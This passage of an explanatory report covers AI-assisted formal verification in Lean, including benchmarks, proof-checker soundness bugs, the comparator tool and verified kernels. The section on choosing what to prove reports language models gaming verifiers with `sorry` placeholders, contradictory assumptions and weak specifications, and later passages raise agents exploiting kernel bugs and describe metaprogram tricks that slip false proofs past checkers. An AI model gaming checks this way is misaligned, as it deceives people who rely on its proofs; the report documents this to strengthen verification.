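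The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. When a program allocates a byte array, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size for its own bookkeeping. If the requested size is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, but the program reads data into them as if it had the full amount, so it can overwrite the memory beyond them. A tiny ZIP archive with that size in its header can trigger the overflow. When Gopinathan wrote about the bug, it affected every version of Lean 4 and a fix was pending.

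No proof about lean-zip could have caught this, because such proofs assume that the compiler and runtime work correctly. Using a single language for programs and proofs removes one translation, but the compiler must still translate Lean to machine code.

A smaller experiment had similar results. In ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a programmer learning Lean describes writing a decompressor for Zstandard, a newer compression format. Several language models proved four properties of its central lookup table, for instance that the decoder can never jump outside it. The proofs took about 20 minutes and a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription's quota. The models had to change some of the code first, because its imperative style made proofs harder. The finished decompressor, which the programmer calls a toy, ran ten times slower than the standard tool.

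### Programs in Rust, proofs in Lean

A tenfold slowdown would be unacceptable for much production software, most of which is already written in other languages. Companies that use Lean for verification have often connected it to Rust instead of replacing Rust.

AWS does this for Cedar, its language for rules about who may do what in an application. It maintains a Lean model of Cedar that is about a tenth the size of the Rust program customers use. One theorem about the model guarantees that Cedar denies a request if any rule forbids it, even if other rules permit it. According to a May 2026 talk by de Moura, AWS compares the answers of the model and the Rust program on about 100 million random tests every night, and it releases no version of Cedar unless the model, the proofs and the tests are up to date. So the proofs cover the model, and only tests connect the model to the Rust program.

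Microsoft avoids the second version in its work on SymCrypt, its core cryptographic library, which it has rewritten in Rust. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean functions, and the team proves theorems about those. Engineers can write normal Rust, including optimizations for particular processors, and the team adapts the proofs when the code changes. Son Ho, who works on the project, says, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." But the guarantee depends on Aeneas translating correctly, a dependence de Moura wants to avoid. Aeneas also covers only safe Rust, the part of the language in which the compiler enforces memory safety. For unsafe Rust, a Google team is building Anneal, which lets developers write Lean specifications in the comments of their Rust code.

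Even a program written in Lean may be deployed without using Lean's compiler. AWS uses SampCert to generate the random noise that protects individuals in statistical data. Its developers wrote it and proved it correct in Lean, but they produce the deployed code with their own extraction tool, so they have to trust that tool instead of the compiler.

In his essay, de Moura treats verifying existing code as a first phase. In the second, people will rebuild the foundations of software, such as cryptography, compression, storage engines and compilers, in Lean with proofs from the start. Both phases use the same libraries and proof automation, so what people build now to verify Rust programs will still be useful later. AWS already has a compiler for AI chips written in half a million lines of Lean, but de Moura says the team uses Lean mainly as a programming language, and he calls the proofs a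 bonus.

### Lean, Dafny and Verus

In direct comparisons, AI systems have done better at writing verified programs with solver-based tools than in Lean, even though de Moura expects Lean's visible goals to help them. In Dafny, for example, a programmer writes conditions next to the code, and an SMT solver tries to prove that the code meets them. Verus does the same for Rust.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The share of tasks that at least one model solved was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models had trained much more on Lean mathematics than on Lean programs. Their setup also let a model see the state of its Lean proof only about five times per task, while a person sees it constantly, so the models got little of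 the feedback that de Moura's argument relies on.

The three sets of tasks also differed. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using equivalent specifications of the same 77 textbook algorithms in all three languages. GPT-5.3 Codex had 8 rounds to correct its work and Gemini 3 Flash had 15. The table counts a solution only if the verifier accepted it and a language model judged that it used the requested algorithm.

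| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |

In Dafny the models could work mostly on the program's logic. In Lean they got stuck searching for the right proof steps and sometimes invented tactics or lemmas. Zhao and colleagues concede that some of their specifications are unnatural in Lean, though this probably doesn't explain a gap of this size.

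Such scores go out of date quickly. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the best single model went from 68% to 89% in little more than a year. On CLEVER, a Lean benchmark, Bursuc's nine models together had solved only 8% of the tasks. In May 2026, researchers reported high success rates on CLEVER for Claude Code, an AI agent, according to a summary by ScienceToStartup. This fits de Moura's view that feedback matters, but Claude Code also benefited from a newer model.

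Lean users may not have to give up Dafny's style of working, because Velvet is a Dafny-like verifier inside Lean. In preliminary results from the Lean FRO, Velvet was about three times slower than Dafny until a developer moved it to a new framework for handling large numbers of proof obligations. It then beat Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks.

A much larger project used Rocq instead of Lean. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The Russian news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации* (2026) that the proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq. The team automatically turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into specifications, and Claude proved that the tested code would not crash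 on any input below 64 MB. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds only for the tested entry points, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Claude also proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for the format, a stronger result than a round-trip proof.

The proofs about the 123 libraries concern compiled machine code, so a compiler error cannot invalidate them. Writing a program in Lean does not give that protection. Rocq resembles Lean in its logic and its visible goals, and in that respect the project supports de Moura's argument. But the project also shows that AI can verify software on a large scale without anyone first rewriting the software in the language of the proofs.

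### Choosing what to prove

"A proof cannot be gamed," de Moura writes, but an AI can exploit a weak specification. Zhao and colleagues found that half of GPT-5.3 Codex's Lean solutions that passed the verifier failed the later check. Across the three languages, some models cheated with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or with contradictory assumptions. Others implemented an easier algorithm that met the same specification. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated.

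In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7 in an existing system that generates programs by way of Dafny. On one set of Python tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no condition on their results, so Dafny had checked properties such as termination, not whether the answers were right. The system's prompt did not include an instruction to write such conditions, so the 94.7% figure is mainly a warning about what people count as "verified".

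Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every program to satisfy a named specification, but 11% of the verified programs in one set of Rust tasks and 15% in another failed hidden tests. To illustrate the problem, they describe a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result be at least zero, the function can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still pass verification.

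De Moura agrees that people have to read the specification and decide whether it is what they meant. An AI can draft it, but he warns against relying on an AI's plain-language summary, because a mistake or deception in the summary would defeat the purpose of the proof. This is one of his arguments for a language with readable notation. A slow program also makes a useful specification, because people can run it and look at the answers.

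Some projects already divide the work this way. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), AI agents wrote Rocq proofs about existing C code from a compression library in 1,595 sessions, while people kept control of the specifications. Most people would agree on what a compression library should do, but de Moura points out that specifications for a medical device or a voting system also involve values. He adds that a formal specification doesn't settle questions of value, but lets others see how someone has answered them.

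## Can Lean's proof checker be trusted when AI writes the proofs?

Once people agree on a specification, the reliability of a proof depends on the program that checks it. In March 2026 de Moura explained why he trusts Lean's checker even when an AI writes the proof. The AI may guess, search or use unreliable tools, because a small kernel checks the result and independent checkers can recheck it. The best known of these is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. He added that the known errors had all been outside Lean's core logic, and that an independent checker had always caught them. Four months later, people using AI found several bugs in the kernel.

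### Checking a proof from someone you don't trust

De Moura's earlier advice to "hack without fear" works well for honest mistakes. A malicious tactic is harder to handle, because it is a program that runs in the same process as the kernel. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a cloud service for checking AI-written proofs in bulk, points out that the features that make Lean expressive also let a file compile without proving the intended statement. For example, the file can add an axiom, or use a metaprogram to put a theorem directly into Lean's records without the kernel checking it. AXLE's tool rejects extra axioms but does not defend against unchecked theorems added this way.

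The Lean FRO launched comparator in June 2026 to address this problem. The user puts the theorem in one file, without a proof, and the AI's attempt in another. Comparator compiles the attempt in a sandbox and exports the finished terms as plain data. It then checks that the theorem is still the one the user asked for, that the proof uses only permitted axioms (normally Lean's three standard ones), and that a fresh copy of the kernel accepts it. According to comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package registry, this works only if the sandbox is secure and the kernel is correct. If the user also turns on nanoda, a second checker, only one of the two checkers has to be correct. The sample configuration leaves nanoda off.

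No checker can determine whether the theorem in the first file matches what its author meant. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), AI agents wrote all the Lean code for a result in quantum complexity theory. The team ran comparator on the code, and then they and an author of the original paper read the main theorem and every definition it depends on, down to Lean's primitives. Few AI-written proofs get this much attention. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that nobody had yet tested that code systematically.

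### The Lean Kernel Arena

In January 2026, Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO opened the Lean Kernel Arena, a test of the checkers themselves, for discussion. It covers only the last step, in which a checker accepts or rejects an exported proof. These exports are much longer than the proofs people write. In the discussion under Breitner (2026), *Lean Kernel Arena*, James Hanson mentions a basic fact about addition, *n* + (*m* + 1) = (*n* + *m*) + 1. Its proof in Lean is the single word `rfl`, but the export is 572 lines long because it spells out every term and includes all the definitions involved.

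The Lean Kernel Arena had five checkers in February and 36 by late November, including some in COBOL, Fortran and TeX. Each runs on 150 valid proofs and 97 invalid ones, plus 30 corner cases that don't count toward the score. Any checker that accepts an invalid proof ranks below all those that don't, however fast it is. Eleven entries have a perfect score, including the official kernel. Rechecking also takes little processor time now. The official kernel needs about 34 minutes for all of mathlib, and the fastest checker needs about one.

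The 36 checkers are not all independent of one another. Breitner noted that people writing a checker have little to go by except the official kernel, because Lean has no clear specification for external checkers. If they copy the kernel's behavior, they may copy its errors too. This risk is most obvious for lean4lean, which Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean and derived directly from the C++ kernel. According to its entry in the Lean Kernel Arena, the two probably share some bugs.

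Tristan Stérin tested several checkers more adversarially by having Claude Opus 4.6 look for proofs of `False`, a proposition that should have no proof. Anyone who proves `False` can prove every other statement too. Claude found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq and two in nanoda, but none in Lean's official kernel. The kernel's result is encouraging, but one model's failure to find a bug is weak evidence that there isn't one.

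### The bugs of July 2026

On July 22 the Lean developers fixed a soundness bug, an error that lets a proof checker accept a proof of something false. Patrick Hulin had found it with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) plays down the bug's importance on the grounds that only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program could already get false proofs accepted in cruder ways. The bug did not affect Comparator.

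The next bug was more serious. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Mathematicians have tried to settle it for almost a century. Lean detected no gaps in Kumar's proof, and both Lean and a copy of nanoda accepted it.

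The proof was still wrong. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan, who had tested lean-zip in April, reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The developers posted a fix one hour later and released version 4.32.2 the same day.

De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to nested inductive types, which are data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose nodes hold lists of trees. The kernel left one part of certain definitions of this kind unchecked. Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the error, because the elaborator checks that part before the kernel receives the definition. But a metaprogram can send a definition straight to the kernel. The false proof also survived export, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that comparator could therefore accept it too.

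Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel missed, but Kumar's copy was a week old and had an unrelated error, which Jeremy Chen had reported and which had since been fixed. In the proof, the part that the kernel didn't check was one that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report.

The developers then went through the rest of the kernel. Version 4.33.0, released on August 10, fixed three more soundness bugs and a possible fourth, and added checks in several other places. According to The Lean Language Reference, one of the three could also get past comparator unless the user had turned on an external checker such as nanoda. That bug involved universe levels, the numbers Lean uses to rank types to avoid the paradoxes that a type of all types would cause.

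De Moura's first claim from March still holds, because the July bugs were programming mistakes and fixing them did not require changing the logic. His second claim is no longer true as he stated it, because a widely used independent checker had accepted a false proof. However, no single error had made both programs accept a false proof, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected Kumar's proof.

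Checking a proof with two programs still protects well against accidents if the programs have different bugs, because an honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger both. But someone who knows both bugs can write a proof that exploits both, and strong AI models make such bugs easier to find. Lean4lean didn't help in this case because it had inherited the kernel's error.

Some people also worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug on its own because that was easier than proving the theorem. In December 2026 Breitner wrote that he had never seen an agent try this in Lean unless asked to. But models did take easier shortcuts with `sorry` and weak specifications in the benchmarks in the previous section, so the possibility is hard to dismiss.

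### A false proof with a sound kernel

In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* disclosed a different kind of failure. The security company was testing GPT-5.6 for code review when it found a way to "prove" the theorem in a few lines of Lean, compared with 13 million lines in Anthropic's genuine formalization.

The trick relied on `native_decide`, a tactic for proofs that involve a lot of computation. The kernel can be slow at evaluating terms, so `native_decide` compiles the computation, runs it and adds the answer as an axiom. The proof then depends on the compiled code being correct, and that code may differ from the function's logical definition.

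For a Lean function that extracts part of a string, the logical definition and the compiled code gave different results when the starting position was extremely large. The definition returned the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Trail of Bits proved the first result by ordinary evaluation and the second with `native_decide`. The two results contradict each other, so together they imply any statement, including both Fermat's Last Theorem and its negation.

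The kernel checked the proof correctly here, but the proof relied on a false axiom. Ordinary proofs don't depend on the compiler, as Bailey explains in the online book *Type Checking in Lean 4*, but a proof by `native_decide` does.

This failure is also much easier to spot than the one in July, because Lean's command `#print axioms` lists the extra axiom and comparator rejects it under its usual settings. The false Collatz proof had no extra axiom to detect. About 90 minutes after the report, a Lean developer proposed a fix for the part of the bug that threatened memory safety. Another contributor removed the remaining disagreement five days later.

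### Is too much in the kernel?

The Collatz episode prompted a more basic objection from Lawrence Paulson, the creator of the proof assistant Isabelle. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on the blog Machine Logic, he says he thinks Lean puts too much in its kernel, though he acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. In Isabelle, a package outside the kernel builds complicated data types from simpler concepts, and the kernel checks each step. If the package has a bug, the definition fails, but nobody can use the bug to prove something false.

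The reply is that proofs containing usable programs need a richer logic. In Lean, a function such as `simplify` is a term that the kernel can evaluate, and the types of other terms can depend on the result. The kernel therefore has to handle data types and recursion.

This is a good reason to have inductive types in the kernel, but it doesn't explain why the kernel has to handle nested ones directly. In Lean 3, the front end translated nested types into simple ones before the kernel saw them. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro contrasts Lean 3's clean record on soundness with the features that Lean 4's developers added to the kernel for speed, some of which introduced bugs. So Paulson has a point about the part of the kernel that failed in July. The developers have since begun the Kernel Logic Renovation, which should make checkers easier to write.

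### A checker with a proof

Even a smaller kernel can contain mistakes, so Breitner wanted a checker that was itself verified. Under his close supervision, Claude wrote con-leche, a checker in Lean, and proved it consistent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) calls it the first kernel of its kind.

"Consistent" here means that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, one can interpret every type as a set and every term as a member of its type's set. `False` becomes the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it. The theorem applies to con-leche's checking algorithm and covers the kind of programming mistake behind the July bugs.

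The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean can't prove its own consistency. The usual choice of set theory is ZFC, the standard axioms, plus infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that the standard ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones never reach them, and ZFC alone can't prove they exist.

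Bresolin and Mamino recall in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that this theory and Lean's are equiconsistent, meaning that if either contains a contradiction, so does the other. They also show that the two prove the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which concerns natural numbers and sets of them. Anyone who accepts this set theory therefore has no reason to doubt Lean's logic in particular.

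Con-leche's proof leaves some practical risks. The official kernel checked it, and that kernel had just turned out to have bugs. But the proof does not rely on that kernel alone, because the Arena includes con-leche's development among its tests, and nanoda and most of the other full checkers also accept it.

A harder problem is that con-leche runs on Lean's compiler and runtime, which nobody has verified. Gopinathan's memory overflow was in that runtime. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into Rust and used Aeneas to prove that the result, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so it would be very hard to get a false proof past both checkers.

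Con-leche is also fast. In the Arena it checks mathlib in about half the processor time of the official kernel, and de Moura reports about 100 seconds on eight threads. It accepts none of the Arena's invalid proofs and rejects none of the valid ones, but it declines nine tests, which the Arena does not count as errors. One of them is the Lean development for Cedar, the AWS policy language, so con-leche can't yet replace the other checkers everywhere.

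Since version 4.35.0, in October 2026, users no longer have to set this up themselves. The command `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel in a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, as well as a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted.

In November Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how the people who rushed to check the proof used the new checker, con-leche.
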